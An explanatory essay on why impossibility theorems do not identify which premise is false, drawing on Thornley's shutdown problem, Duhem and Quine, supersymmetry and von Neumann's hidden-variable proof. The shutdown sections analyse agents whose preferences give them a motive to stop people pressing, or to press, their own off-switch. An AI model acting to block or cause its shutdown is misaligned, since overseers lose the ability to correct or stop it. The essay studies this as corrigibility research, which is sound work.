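# Which premise does an impossibility theorem about agents refute?

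## Why an impossibility proof does not say which premise is false

An impossibility theorem, or no-go theorem, shows that certain conditions cannot all hold at once. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proved several about agents, meaning people, machines or anything else whose behaviour an observer can describe in terms of beliefs and preferences. The conditions the proof uses are its premises. Some are stated in the theorem, while others are built into a definition or the choice of model and are easy to overlook.

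An impossibility theorem about agents proves that every agent fails at least one of the theorem's premises, but it does not identify which one. People tend to read it as refuting one premise in particular, the target, which is usually a property somebody wanted an agent to have, such as leaving its own off-switch alone or trusting the machines it builds. They conclude that no agent can have that property, but the proof leaves open that an agent has it and fails a different premise instead. Philosophers use the term underdetermination for cases where proof or evidence does not settle which of several claims to reject. Choosing which one to reject takes a further reason, and theorists disagree about what sort of reason would do.

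### Three trajectories and four premises

The study of artificial agents provides a small example. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley asked how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved three theorems that show precisely why this is difficult, and his *MLAB Talk on the Shutdown Problem* simplifies part of the argument to three possible courses of events.

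A trajectory is a full sequence of states of the world and actions by the agent. In the short trajectory, s, somebody presses the shutdown button early and the agent shuts down early. In the long trajectories, l1 and l2, somebody presses it late. Suppose the agent's job is to discover facts, and that it discovers four in l1 and five in l2.

To say what the agent prefers, Thornley starts from weak preference, which is roughly the relation of ranking one option at least as high as another. He defines three further relations from it:

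- The agent strictly prefers X to Y if it weakly prefers X to Y and does not weakly prefer Y to X. "Prefers" without an adverb means this.
- The agent is indifferent between X and Y if it weakly prefers each to the other.
- The agent has a preferential gap between X and Y if it weakly prefers neither to the other.

An agent that lacks a preference between two options may be indifferent or have a preferential gap. Slightly improving one option turns indifference into a preference, but it may leave a preferential gap in place. *MLAB Talk on the Shutdown Problem* illustrates indifference with two envelopes that each hold three dollar bills. If a dollar is added to one envelope, you prefer that one. The talk illustrates a preferential gap with a choice between a career as an accountant and a career in the circus. At some salaries you would prefer neither career, and you would still prefer neither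 if the circus paid a dollar more.

Now take four premises about the agent:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Equivalently, it has no preferential gaps.
- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it weakly prefers X to Z.
- Usefulness: the agent prefers l2 to l1.
- Neutrality: the agent lacks a preference between s and l1, and also between s and l2.

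Thornley states Completeness and Transitivity for lotteries, which assign probabilities to trajectories. This does not affect the argument here, because a single trajectory is a lottery that gives that trajectory probability 1.

Usefulness is a modest demand. If the button is pressed at the same time either way, an agent that doesn't care whether it finds four facts or five won't be much good at finding facts. Neutrality is there because designers don't want the agent to have a motive to influence when the button is pressed. If the agent prefers l2 to s and can make an early press less likely, it has a motive to do so. If it prefers s to l1, it may have a motive to press the button itself.

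The four premises contradict one another. The derivation takes six lines:

1. The agent strictly prefers neither s to l1 nor l1 to s. (Neutrality)
2. It weakly prefers s to l1, or l1 to s, or both. (Completeness)
3. If only one of those weak preferences held, it would be a strict preference, and line 1 excludes that. So both hold, and in particular the agent weakly prefers l1 to s.
4. The same reasoning applied to s and l2 shows that the agent weakly prefers s to l2.
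5. Since it weakly prefers l1 to s, and s to l2, it weakly prefers l1 to l2. (Transitivity)
6. But it strictly prefers l2 to l1, which means that it does not weakly prefer l1 to l2. (Usefulness)

Lines 5 and 6 cannot both be true, so no agent satisfies all four premises.

### Four ways out

The derivation uses all four premises, and an agent can violate any one of them while satisfying the other three. Each row of the table demonstrates this with a pattern of preferences that violates only the premise on the left. The proof therefore does not establish the natural reading, that a useful agent cannot be neutral about its own shutdown.

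| Premise violated | Between s and l1 | Between s and l2 | Between l1 and l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | preferential gap | preferential gap | prefers l2 |
| Transitivity | indifferent | indifferent | prefers l2 |
| Usefulness | indifferent | indifferent | indifferent |
| Neutrality | prefers l1 | prefers l2 | prefers l2 |

The agent that violates Completeness has no preference between early and late shutdown, much as you might have none between a career in accountancy and one in the circus. It would rather find five facts than four, but one more fact does not give it a preference between a long trajectory and a short one. Its preferences are transitive because it has only one weak preference between different trajectories, for l2 over l1, and a violation would need at least two.

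Violating Transitivity looks stranger, though people may do it too. Someone who can't taste half a spoonful's difference in the sugar in their coffee might be indifferent between one spoonful and one and a half, and between one and a half and two, yet prefer two to one. The agent in the table has the same pattern of preferences, with s corresponding to one and a half spoonfuls. It weakly prefers l1 to s and s to l2, but does not weakly prefer l1 to l2.

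An agent that violates usefulness is indifferent among all three trajectories. It will not interfere with the button, and it has no preference for finding more facts over fewer.

The agent that violates neutrality ranks l2 first, l1 second and s last. This ranking is complete and transitive, and it gives the agent a motive to keep people away from the button. Other rankings violate neutrality too. With l2 fixed above l1, there are five places to put s: above both, level with l2, between them, level with l1, or below both. Each includes a preference between s and at least one long trajectory. For each of the other premises, the pattern in the table is the only one on these three trajectories that violates that premise while satisfying the rest.

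The derivation gives no reason to favour one row over another. Someone who says that the theorem rules out neutrality has assumed that the agent is complete, transitive and useful. If they assumed neutrality instead of Completeness and kept the other two assumptions, the same six lines would validly rule out Completeness.

### Which premise fails can depend on a definition

The agent that violates Completeness and the agent that violates Transitivity have the same strict preferences. Both prefer l2 to l1, and neither has a strict preference in the other two comparisons. They differ only in that the first has a preferential gap in those comparisons, while the second is indifferent. This difference is hard to detect from behaviour, because Thornley links it to strict preference. On his account, an agent reliably avoids an action if it strictly prefers another available one, so two agents with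 the same strict preferences reliably avoid the same actions.

As *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) recounts, Leonard Savage discussed the difficulty of telling indifference from incompleteness in 1954, in a founding work of modern decision theory. He chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to", which is complete almost by default, since an agent cannot strictly prefer X to Y and also Y to X. Under this relation, every lack of strict preference counts as indifference, so both agents are classified as violating Transitivity.

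*MLAB Talk on the Shutdown Problem* instead counts a lack of preference as indifference only if every improvement or worsening of either option would produce a preference. Since l2 is an improvement on l1 and neither agent prefers l2 to s, neither agent is indifferent between s and l1. By this definition, both agents violate Completeness. The derivation does not use Transitivity, because the definition of indifference fills the same role.

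Even given a full description of an agent's strict preferences, there may be no answer to which premise the agent violates until someone fixes a definition. Completeness and Transitivity offer two separate ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion only when weak preference is a basic notion, as in Thornley's published paper.

### Fifteen sets to reject, and a premise nobody listed

There are 15 ways to reject one or more of the four premises: four single premises, six pairs, four triples, and all four together. For each of these, some possible agent violates the rejected premises and satisfies the rest. For example, an agent that prefers l2 to l1, l1 to s, and s to l2 violates Transitivity and neutrality but satisfies the other two.

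In practice, people focus on the smallest sets of premises whose rejection removes the contradiction, because the theorem gives no reason to reject more. Dropping Completeness is enough, so somebody who also drops Transitivity needs to give other grounds for doing so. In this example the smallest sets have one member each, because any three of the premises are consistent. In a theorem where some of the premises are inconsistent among themselves, dropping only a premise outside that group would not remove the contradiction.

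This is a rule of economy, though, and logic does not guarantee that following it leads to the truth. The proof shows that at least one premise is false, but several may be. An existing agent's preferences, for example, may well be both incomplete and intransitive.

The count of fifteen also assumes that we have found all the premises, and there is at least one more. The derivation assumes that the agent's preference between s and l1 stays the same whatever else the agent could choose. Thornley states this assumption as a condition called Option Set Independence. An agent that violates it might prefer l2 when only the long trajectories are available, but be indifferent whenever it is choosing between s and one long trajectory. Line 5 could not then combine these preferences, because they come from different option sets. Counting this premise brings the number of sets to 31.

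These conditions are also disputed. *Constructive Decision Theory* lists Savage, Aumann, Bewley and Mandler as arguing that rationality does not require Completeness. Thorstad (2026) notes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Temkin has challenged Transitivity and that Sen has challenged the condition that preferences do not depend on which options are available.

### Duhem on testing hypotheses in groups

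Experiments in physics raise a version of this problem. Pierre Duhem (1906) argued in *La Théorie physique*, and at length in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, that a physicist never tests a hypothesis on its own. A single hypothesis predicts nothing until the physicist combines it with many others, including some about how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, at least one of these hypotheses is false, but the experiment does not show which.

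One of his cases concerns polarized light, which vibrates in a fixed direction. F. E. Neumann had assumed that this direction is parallel to what physicists call the plane of polarization. O. Wiener deduced that, if Neumann was right, a beam striking glass at 45° and its reflection should together produce alternating dark and light bands. He ran the experiment, found no bands, and concluded that Neumann was wrong.

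But Wiener's deduction also assumed that light vibrates at right angles to the ray, that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the light's intensity, and that the darkening of a photographic plate indicates that intensity. Henri Poincaré pointed out that Neumann's hypothesis survives the experiment if average potential energy measures the intensity instead. Like a row in the table of preferences, his alternative shows that a different premise could be the false one, because it describes a consistent position in which that premise is false.

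Duhem compared Wiener's method with reduction to absurdity, in which a mathematician assumes a proposition, derives a contradiction and rejects the proposition. The technique works in Euclid because everything else in the derivation is an axiom or already proved, so only the assumption is open to doubt. But Wiener could blame Neumann's hypothesis only by taking the rest of his optics as beyond doubt, and Duhem held that the conclusion was only as justified as Wiener's confidence in those other assumptions.

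An impossibility theorem about agents is also a reduction to absurdity, so it does not show which premise is false. Readers who treat the target as the assumption being tested are taking the other premises as axioms. That may be justified, but the derivation is not evidence that it is.

Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, uses Newton's theory as an example. The theory consists of three laws of motion and a law of gravity, T1 to T4. To derive a prediction O about the solar system, an astronomer must add auxiliary assumptions A, for example about how many planets there are. If O turns out to be false, then at least one of T1, T2, T3, T4 and A is false, but logic alone does not show which.

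Astronomers faced this choice twice in the nineteenth century. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Adams and Leverrier kept Newton's laws and rejected the assumption about the number of planets. They calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position. Mercury's orbit also drifted, by about 41 seconds of arc per century more than the theory allowed. Leverrier again proposed an unknown planet, which he called Vulcan, but nobody could find it. In 1915 Einstein explained the drift by replacing Newton's theory with general relativity, which gave a figure of about 43 seconds. The two failed predictions looked alike, but the false premise was an auxiliary assumption in the first case and the main theory in the second.

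### What Quine added

Duhem confined his thesis to physics and to sciences that use its instruments. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine (1951), in *Two dogmas of empiricism*, extended the idea to everything people believe. He wrote that statements about the external world face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body", which includes geography, atomic physics, mathematics and logic.

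Quine concluded that anyone can hold on to any statement, whatever happens, by making drastic enough changes to their other beliefs. If you look down Elm Street and see no brick houses, you can still believe there are some there by supposing that you are hallucinating. He also concluded that no statement is safe from revision, including the laws of logic. His example was a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the law of the excluded middle, according to which every statement is either true or false.

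Someone could also escape the shutdown contradiction by keeping all the premises and revising the rules of inference that lead from line 1 to line 6. It is hard to see why anyone would, since we use the same rules everywhere else. But because this option exists, the proof alone cannot force anyone to reject a premise.

The claim that hypotheses are tested in groups, so a failed test does not show which one is false, is usually called the Quine–Duhem thesis. Gillies considers the joint label a misnomer because Quine's thesis covers all human knowledge, while Duhem's is limited to physics. He also doubts that Duhem's version holds for all of physics. Kepler's first law says that planets move in ellipses, and enough observed positions off the ellipse would seem to refute it directly. The narrower thesis is enough for impossibility theorems, since it only needs to apply to the several premises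 used in a proof.

The shutdown example raises the problem of which premise to blame, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls holist underdetermination. The entry distinguishes this from contrastive underdetermination, in which the same evidence supports rival theories equally well. If you know only that someone spent ten dollars on one-dollar apples and two-dollar oranges, you can rule out six oranges, but you cannot tell whether they bought one orange or two.

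Duhem thought that physicists use "good sense" to choose which assumption to give up, and Quine thought that people tend to choose the change that disturbs the existing system as little as possible.

### Where the comparison with physics breaks down

Wiener and Leverrier each had an observation that contradicted a prediction. In the shutdown example, the premises conflict with one another, and they would do so even if nobody had ever built an agent. There is therefore no observation, like the drift of Mercury, that every acceptable answer must explain.

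The other difference is that some of the premises are things people want. Leverrier may have hoped that Vulcan existed, but that hope was not part of his theory. Neutrality and usefulness are in the shutdown example because designers would like agents to have them. Rejecting a hypothesis about light only means believing that it is false, whereas a designer who rejects neutrality has to accept an agent that cares whether its shutdown button is pressed, which is a drawback even if the reasoning behind the decision is flawless. A designer may also be able to pick a premise and build an agent that violates it, which no astronomer can do.

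Thornley's theorems extend the small example to lotteries and to actions that require the agent to give something up. They connect an agent's preferences about shutdown with attempts to prevent or cause the pressing of the button. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when an agent's properties tile, meaning that the agent has no motive to change them in itself or its successors. Earlier work on this problem ran into the Löbian obstacle. Because of a theorem in logic, an agent that relies on proof cannot trust a successor that uses the same proof system. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that any set of goals fits any observed behaviour, given a suitable account of how the person plans. Inferring what people value therefore requires an assumption that cannot be learned from watching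 them.

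## The view that the theorem favours no premise

Some philosophers of physics hold that nothing in a no-go theorem determines which premise to reject. In the shutdown example, the same six lines rule out neutrality or Completeness, depending on which of the two we assume. A theorist who publishes a no-go theorem usually lists some premises as assumptions and states the denial of another as the conclusion, but this is only a choice of presentation.

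Checking the proof again, by hand or by computer, doesn't show which premise is the most doubtful either. It only makes us more confident that at least one is false. Descriptions of no-go theorems differ on whether they single out a premise. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026), a review of recent work in physics, describes them as requiring only that physicists abandon at least one assumption, while *No-Go Theorems and the Foundations of Quantum Physics* (2019) describes them as suggesting that a specific assumption cannot be true.

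The philosopher Dardashti (2021) defends the view in detail in *No-Go Theorems*. His main example is a goal that most physicists gave up because of a theorem and that a few others then achieved.

### Combining two kinds of symmetry

A symmetry in physics is a change that leaves the laws unchanged. Moving an experiment a metre to the left, or running it a day later, is an external symmetry, because it acts on position in space and time. An internal symmetry acts on something else, such as the type of particle. In 1932 Werner Heisenberg introduced one that exchanges protons and neutrons, which respond alike to the strong nuclear force.

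The two kinds of symmetry can be combined trivially by putting both sets of operations side by side. An internal operation and an external one then commute, meaning that their order makes no difference, and we learn nothing about either kind of symmetry from the other. In the 1960s physicists wanted a non-trivial combination. If Heisenberg's symmetry commutes with shifts in space and time, protons and neutrons must have exactly the same mass, but their masses differ slightly. A non-trivial combination might have explained the difference, and might also have brought particles with different spins into one family. A symmetry called SU(6) united particles with different spins in a family of 56 states, but only in a theory without relativity.

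Attempts at a relativistic version failed, and several no-go theorems followed. In 1964 W. D. McGlinn considered larger symmetries built only from the original two. He proved that if the internal operations commute with rotations and changes of velocity, they also commute with shifts in space and time, which leaves only the trivial combination.

The next year Lochlainn O'Raifeartaigh dropped the restriction to the original two symmetries and required only that finitely many basic operations generate the larger symmetry. He found four possible cases, one of which was McGlinn's. The mathematics allowed a non-trivial combination in the other three, but O'Raifeartaigh argued that these cases made no physical sense. In one, shifts in space and time would need more than four dimensions.

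Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula removed the requirement of finiteness in 1967. They worked with the S-matrix, which physicists use to calculate the probability of each outcome when particles collide. They proved that only the trivial combination is possible, given five conditions. One was that there are finitely many types of particle below any given mass, and another was that any two particles scatter off each other at almost every energy. They admitted that a third was "both technical and ugly". Their theorem ended most work on the subject, since theorists had relaxed one premise after another and the goal still seemed out of reach.

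But all these theorists had also assumed, without listing it as a premise, that symmetries form a Lie algebra, a structure in which any two operations a and b are related through the commutator, ab − ba. *The discovery of supergravity and its early development* (2025) calls this the hidden assumption. In a graded Lie algebra, some operations are related through ab + ba instead. Mathematicians had known of such structures since the mid-1950s, and a theory that uses one can combine internal and external symmetries non-trivially. The result is supersymmetry, which links particles of whole-number spin to particles of half-integer spin. It shows that a consistent theory can do what the theorems seemed to forbid. Only experiment can show whether nature has this symmetry.

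According to Dardashti, the physicists who found supersymmetry were not trying to escape the theorem. Bruno Zumino, in *Supersymmetry Then and Now*, counts three independent discoveries, including his own with Julius Wess. In Moscow, Yuri Golfand and his student Evgeny Likhtman wanted to explain why processes involving the weak nuclear force differ from their mirror images. Physicists then believed that the neutrino has no mass, and in Kharkov, Dmitri Volkov and Vladimir Akulov hoped to explain why. Wess and Zumino extended to four dimensions a symmetry that string theorists had found in two. None of the original papers mentioned Coleman and Mandula. Wess and Zumino remarked only later, in a footnote, that their model seemed to violate the theorem.

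Golfand is a partial exception. Castellani (2025) quotes, in *From Symmetry to Supersymmetry to Supergravity*, Golfand and Likhtman's recollection that Golfand had studied similar extensions earlier, "wishing to come across new no-go theorems". Shifman adds in *Introduction to the Yuri Golfand Memorial Volume* that Golfand also wanted to get round the existing ones. So the theorem may have helped prompt one of the three discoveries.

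Castellani also writes that the theorem was so precise that it suggested a unique way round it. This seems to count against Dardashti, since it would mean that a no-go theorem can show which premise to change. Castellani's evidence is a 1975 proof by Haag, Łopuszański and Sohnius that the supersymmetry algebra is the only graded Lie algebra of S-matrix symmetries consistent with relativistic quantum theory. But this is a further theorem, and it leaves a single option only for someone who has already decided to keep the physics and change the algebra.

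### Five elements, and what it means to deny each

Dardashti divides a no-go theorem into five elements. The goal is what somebody hoped to achieve. The physical assumptions are claims about the world, and the mathematical structure is the mathematics used to express those claims and reason from them. The framework is the setting for the argument, such as pure mathematics, a particular theory or a simplified model. The background assumptions, if there are any, are well-supported claims that the derivation does not use but that its result may contradict. O'Raifeartaigh's theorem relied on some of these. Three of his cases achieved the goal, but he dismissed them because they conflicted with the rest of physics.

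Denying the goal means saying that nobody can achieve it. Dardashti finds this reaction unsurprising, because the goal is the only element that nobody has established yet. But what people should conclude depends partly on why they wanted the goal. If they wanted to explain an observation, such as the difference in mass between protons and neutrons, it still needs explaining even if a particular explanation fails. If they only wanted to make a calculation easier, giving up the goal matters less.

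Some physical assumptions, such as the conservation of energy, have strong experimental support, while theorists introduce others just to complete a proof. A theorist can split an assumption into parts and give up only one.

It makes little sense to call a framework or a mathematical structure impossible. Denying the framework means asking the question in a different setting. Coleman and Mandula's result, for instance, concerns symmetries of the S-matrix and does not obviously carry over to other formulations of quantum theory. Someone who denies the structure has to look for another, often a more general one. A graded Lie algebra, for example, can describe everything that an ordinary Lie algebra can, and more.

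Dardashti draws five lessons:

1. No-go theorems have more parts than people usually state.
2. The theorem alone does not determine which part to give up.
3. There is therefore no single conclusion that everyone must draw, since scientists differ in which parts they are most willing to change.
4. The mathematical structure deserves more attention than it gets, because experiments bear on it less directly than on claims about the world.
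5. No-go theorems are at first best understood as "go theorems", or invitations to change each part and see what happens.

The last lesson holds only "at first". If every alternative structure leads to a new contradiction or to unacceptable physics, we have more reason to keep the original structure and to think the goal is impossible. Dardashti objects to drawing that conclusion before anyone has examined the alternatives.

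He supports the advice with other cases. In 1981 Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved that physicists cannot simulate neutrinos on a lattice, a grid of points that stands in for space and time. In 1992 David Kaplan found a way round the theorem by giving the lattice an extra dimension. Such cases show that abandoning a goal can be premature, but not how often it is, because Dardashti does not count the theorems that nobody has got round.

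### Fitting the scheme to agents

Dardashti writes about physics, but his scheme also fits the shutdown example, with some strain.

| Element | Coleman and Mandula's theorem | The shutdown example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | a non-trivial combination of symmetries | neutrality between early and late shutdown |
| Physical assumptions | for example, any two particles scatter at almost every energy | Completeness and Transitivity |
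| Background assumptions | none; the result contradicts the goal directly | usefulness |
| Framework | the theory of the S-matrix | decision theory, which describes agents by their preferences |
| Mathematical structure | a Lie algebra | a weak preference relation that stays the same whatever options are available |

Completeness could go in a different row. It is a claim about the agent if weak preference is a basic notion, but it is part of the mathematical structure if we use Savage's relation, which is complete by definition. Dardashti concedes that the line between physical assumptions and structure is not sharp. The difference matters because someone who denies completeness as a claim about the agent is saying that the agent has a preferential gap, whereas someone who denies it as part of the structure is only recommending another way to describe the agent.

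It is also hard to say whether usefulness is a background assumption or part of the goal. An agent that is indifferent among all trajectories is neutral but useless, much as three of O'Raifeartaigh's cases combined the symmetries but gave up sensible physics. That is a reason to treat usefulness as a background assumption. But physicists accept such assumptions because of evidence, whereas usefulness, like neutrality, is included because designers want it. We could therefore equally well make it part of the goal. A designer who denied the goal would then have to say whether to give up neutrality or usefulness.

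### Opposite verdicts on von Neumann's proof

Physicists have had similar trouble deciding whether a premise is a claim or a definition. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof about hidden variables. Quantum mechanics usually gives only the probabilities of measurement results, and hidden variables would be further facts about a system that fix every result in advance. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, set out the four assumptions of the proof, which are roughly these:

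- A′: Every measurable quantity has an average value in a large collection of systems.
- B′: The average of a sum of quantities is the sum of their averages, even if nobody can measure the quantities together.
- I: Each quantity corresponds to one operator, a mathematical object that determines its possible values, and a function of the quantity corresponds to the same function of the operator.
- II: A sum of quantities corresponds to the sum of their operators.

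Von Neumann derived the standard quantum formula for averages from these four assumptions. The formula implies that in any collection of systems, at least one quantity varies from system to system. But if there were hidden variables, we could in principle sort the systems into groups within which no quantity varied. At least one of the four assumptions must therefore fail for those groups.

The physicist John Bell gave an example of the conflict. For certain particles, measuring spin along either of two perpendicular directions, x and y, gives +1 or −1 in suitable units. The sum of the two corresponding operators has the possible values +√2 and −√2. In a group where hidden variables fix every value, the average of each quantity is its value, so B′ requires the value of the sum to equal the sum of the values. But two numbers that are each +1 or −1 add up to −2, 0 or 2, never to +√2 or −√2.

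People agree on the arithmetic but disagree about which assumption to reject. Von Neumann thought that hidden variables could exist only if I and II failed. Because he regarded both as central to quantum mechanics, he concluded that the theory would then have to be "objectively false". Grete Hermann in 1935 and Bell in 1966 rejected B′ instead. Averages over ordinary quantum states obey B′, but Hermann and Bell saw no reason why averages over the finer groups should, so hidden variables might be compatible with everything quantum mechanics predicts. Mermin called B′ silly in *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell* (1993).

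Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, and Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, defend von Neumann by reading B′ as a definition. If nobody can measure two quantities together, we can't find their sum by measuring both and adding the results. On their reading, von Neumann therefore stipulated that the sum is whichever quantity has an average equal to the sum of the two averages. Since a stipulation cannot be false, the theorem counts against I and II instead.

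Bub argues that David Bohm's 1952 hidden-variable theory fits this interpretation. In Bohm's theory, a particle can be at rest in a box even though measuring its momentum never gives zero. The measurement does not reveal a momentum the particle already had, so the particle's own properties do not correspond to operators in the usual way.

Mermin and Schack reply that assumption II already lets us define the sum as the quantity whose operator is the sum of the operators. B′ is then a substantive claim and may be false. The dispute closely resembles the question of whether the shutdown agent violates Completeness or Transitivity, which also has no answer until someone chooses a definition.

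Scholars still disagree about what von Neumann's theorem proved. *Hidden Variables* (2024) maintains that von Neumann never offered a proof that hidden variables are impossible, while *Provability of Consistency* (2026) sides with Hermann and Bell. The theorem affected research even without agreement on this question. Del Santo (2026), in *Schrödinger's unpublished hidden-variable model in the 1944-45 debate*, finds that the search for hidden-variable models practically stopped for more than a decade, partly because of the result and von Neumann's authority.

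Dieks points out that von Neumann's conclusion was more cautious than his reputation suggests. Von Neumann allowed that quantum mechanics might be false, but thought this very unlikely given its achievements. If Dieks is right, von Neumann kept I and II and rejected hidden variables because of those achievements, which are not part of the proof.

### Good sense, small changes and different aims

People who think that the theorem favours no premise still have to explain how anyone chooses which one to reject. Duhem's answer for physics was good sense, a judgement that he thought no rule could replace. He admitted that it is vague and that rival physicists can each claim to have it for years, but he expected such disputes to end. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the theory that light consists of particles until Léon Foucault showed that light travels faster in air than in water. Biot then gave up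 the theory, although he could have kept it without contradiction by rejecting some other assumption.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether good sense helps much in deciding which premise to reject, and cites Leverrier's predictions of Neptune and Vulcan. He presumably had as much good sense when he predicted Vulcan, which does not exist, as when he predicted Neptune. Duhem's account is better at describing how disputes end than at guiding people during them.

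Quine answered that people change as few beliefs as they can, and choose the ones that matter least to the rest of what they think. He thought they also value simplicity, familiarity, breadth and fruitfulness. When people respond to a no-go theorem, a preference for small changes tends to count against the goal, because nothing else depends on it yet. That may be why so many physicists gave up on combining the two kinds of symmetry.

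Yet the same preference for small changes could have led physicists to supersymmetry. A graded Lie algebra can describe whatever an ordinary one can, so adopting it requires very little change to established physics. We can apply Quine's principle only after deciding what counts as a small change, and people can reasonably differ about that. Dropping Completeness may seem a large change to an economist whose models all assume it and a trivial one to an engineer who has never used it.

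Dardashti puts more weight on the aims of the people involved. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, uses the example of Bell's theorem, which limits how strongly distant measurements can be correlated if all causes act locally. Quantum mechanics predicts correlations beyond this limit, which is a problem for anyone trying to explain the world entirely by local causes. But Cuffaro argues that such results don't constrain someone who wants to build a classical machine that reproduces the same statistics. The machine's parts can send each other signals, so its builder never needed to assume locality.

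### Laudan's objection

Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, argues that philosophers have drawn far too much from the fact that logic leaves such choices open. He mainly criticises Quine's claim that anyone can keep any statement whatever the evidence. Laudan accepts this claim in one sense. If a theory and some auxiliary assumptions together imply a false prediction, you can always save the theory by deleting the assumptions. But those assumptions probably helped the theory to explain other things. Without them, the theory explains less and loses the support of the evidence they linked to it. Two ways of removing a contradiction may therefore be equally consistent even though one is much more reasonable.

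Scientists compare theories using not only deduction but also what philosophers call ampliative rules, which are standards for judging how well evidence supports a conclusion it does not strictly imply. Laudan complains that Quine never showed that these rules also leave the choice between theories open. Even if they sometimes do, this may mean only that a theory has at least one equally well-supported rival. To make reasoned choice pointless, Quine would need the much stronger claim that every rival is equally well supported, which Laudan notes would put a flat earth on a par with a round one.

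The objection also applies to no-go theorems. Even if a proof favours no premise, other considerations may favour one. Giving up usefulness removes the contradiction in the shutdown example just as well as giving up Completeness does, but it is a poor choice for someone who wants the agent to do a job.

Dardashti can accept all of this, since he claims only that the theorem does not settle the matter by itself. Laudan's objection applies to a stronger view, easily confused with Dardashti's, that every way out is equally reasonable and choosing between them is a matter of taste. The history of supersymmetry also counts against that stronger view. Once physicists had working theories based on graded Lie algebras, they had a good reason to blame the hidden assumption about algebra rather than any of the five listed conditions.

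The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Quine against Laudan. In Quine's picture, the ampliative rules are among our beliefs, so we could revise them too, and each proposed revision is likely to look rational by the standards it keeps. Laudan therefore can't take the rules for granted when he replies to Quine. This defence seems right but has limited force in practice. Two physicists who both think that a theory should explain as much as possible can't ignore that standard just because somebody else might reject it.

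The reply is more troubling when theorists have different standards, which may be common in the study of agents. Suppose one person gives up Completeness because designers need neutrality, and another gives up neutrality because they think a rational agent must have complete preferences. A rule for weighing evidence does not tell us which reason is better, because one is about what designers need and the other is about what rationality requires.

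Such rules are more useful when the premises are claims of fact. Bayesians, who measure support by probability, hold that two theories that start with different probabilities can still differ in probability after passing the same tests. Some philosophers have used similar reasoning to divide the blame when a test fails.

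## The view that blame can be shared out by probability

Bayesians represent a person's confidence in a hypothesis as a probability between 0 and 1, with a rule for changing it when new evidence comes in. On their account, blame for a failed prediction is a matter of degree, because the failure can leave one of the hypotheses behind the prediction almost as probable as before and make another very improbable.

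### Newton's theory and the moon

Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, revisits an example from a paper he published in 1979. Astronomers had observed that the moon was gradually speeding up. Laplace derived this from Newton's theory, and scientists hailed the result as a triumph. Adams then found an error in Laplace's mathematics, and once he corrected it, the theory no longer fitted the observations. Scientists treated this as a minor embarrassment and blamed the auxiliary hypothesis that tidal friction and similar influences were too small to matter.

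Dorling asked whether this was reasonable or just loyalty to Newton. He guessed that a typical scientist of the time would have given Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary hypothesis 0.6, and he treated the two as independent. Each can be true or false, so there are four possibilities. The Bayesian rule multiplies the probability of each possibility by the probability it gives the observation, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

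| Newton's theory | Auxiliary hypothesis | Probability before | Relative strength of prediction | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| true | false | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| false | true | 0.06 | 1/50 | 0.0012 |
| false | false | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |

The first row gets 0 because the two hypotheses together contradict the observation. If the auxiliary hypothesis is false, tides or something like them could explain the observation whether or not Newton was right. In the third row, a rival theory has to explain the observation without such effects, and Dorling estimated that only about a fiftieth of a scientist's confidence in the rivals belonged to theories that could. The products add up to 0.4012. The rows where Newton's theory is true contribute 0.36, so its new probability is 0.36/0.4012, or about 0.897. The rows where the auxiliary hypothesis is true contribute only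 0.0012, so its probability falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

According to *The Duhem Problem* (2018), Dorling also calculated that if Laplace had been right, the probability of the theory would have risen to 0.996 and that of the auxiliary hypothesis to 0.964. Success would therefore have raised the theory's probability much more than failure lowered it, which matches how scientists reacted.

Newton's theory would have survived even if it had started out as the less probable of the two. If we swap the starting probabilities, so that the theory has 0.6 and the auxiliary hypothesis 0.9, they end up at about 0.56 and 0.067, and the auxiliary hypothesis still takes nearly all the blame. The figure of 1/50 protects the theory, and it is that low because almost all the theory's rivals had the same trouble with the moon. Dorling contrasts this with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would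 fall under capitalism. Rival theories had no difficulty explaining the rise that occurred, so the failed prediction counted more heavily against Marx's theory.

### Where the numbers come from

Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, calls this sort of calculation a homework problem. We already know which hypothesis the scientists blamed, and the exercise is to find probabilities that give the same verdict. Swapping the two hypotheses throughout, including in the figure of 1/50, gives the opposite verdict by the same method. Duhem's problem therefore remains, now as the problem of justifying the probabilities.

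Mayo would instead ask whether the auxiliary hypothesis had passed a severe test, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were false. If it had not, scientists had no good grounds for blaming Newton's theory. But they did not yet have positive grounds for blaming the auxiliary hypothesis either, so Mayo thinks the evidence did not justify giving it a probability as low as 0.003.

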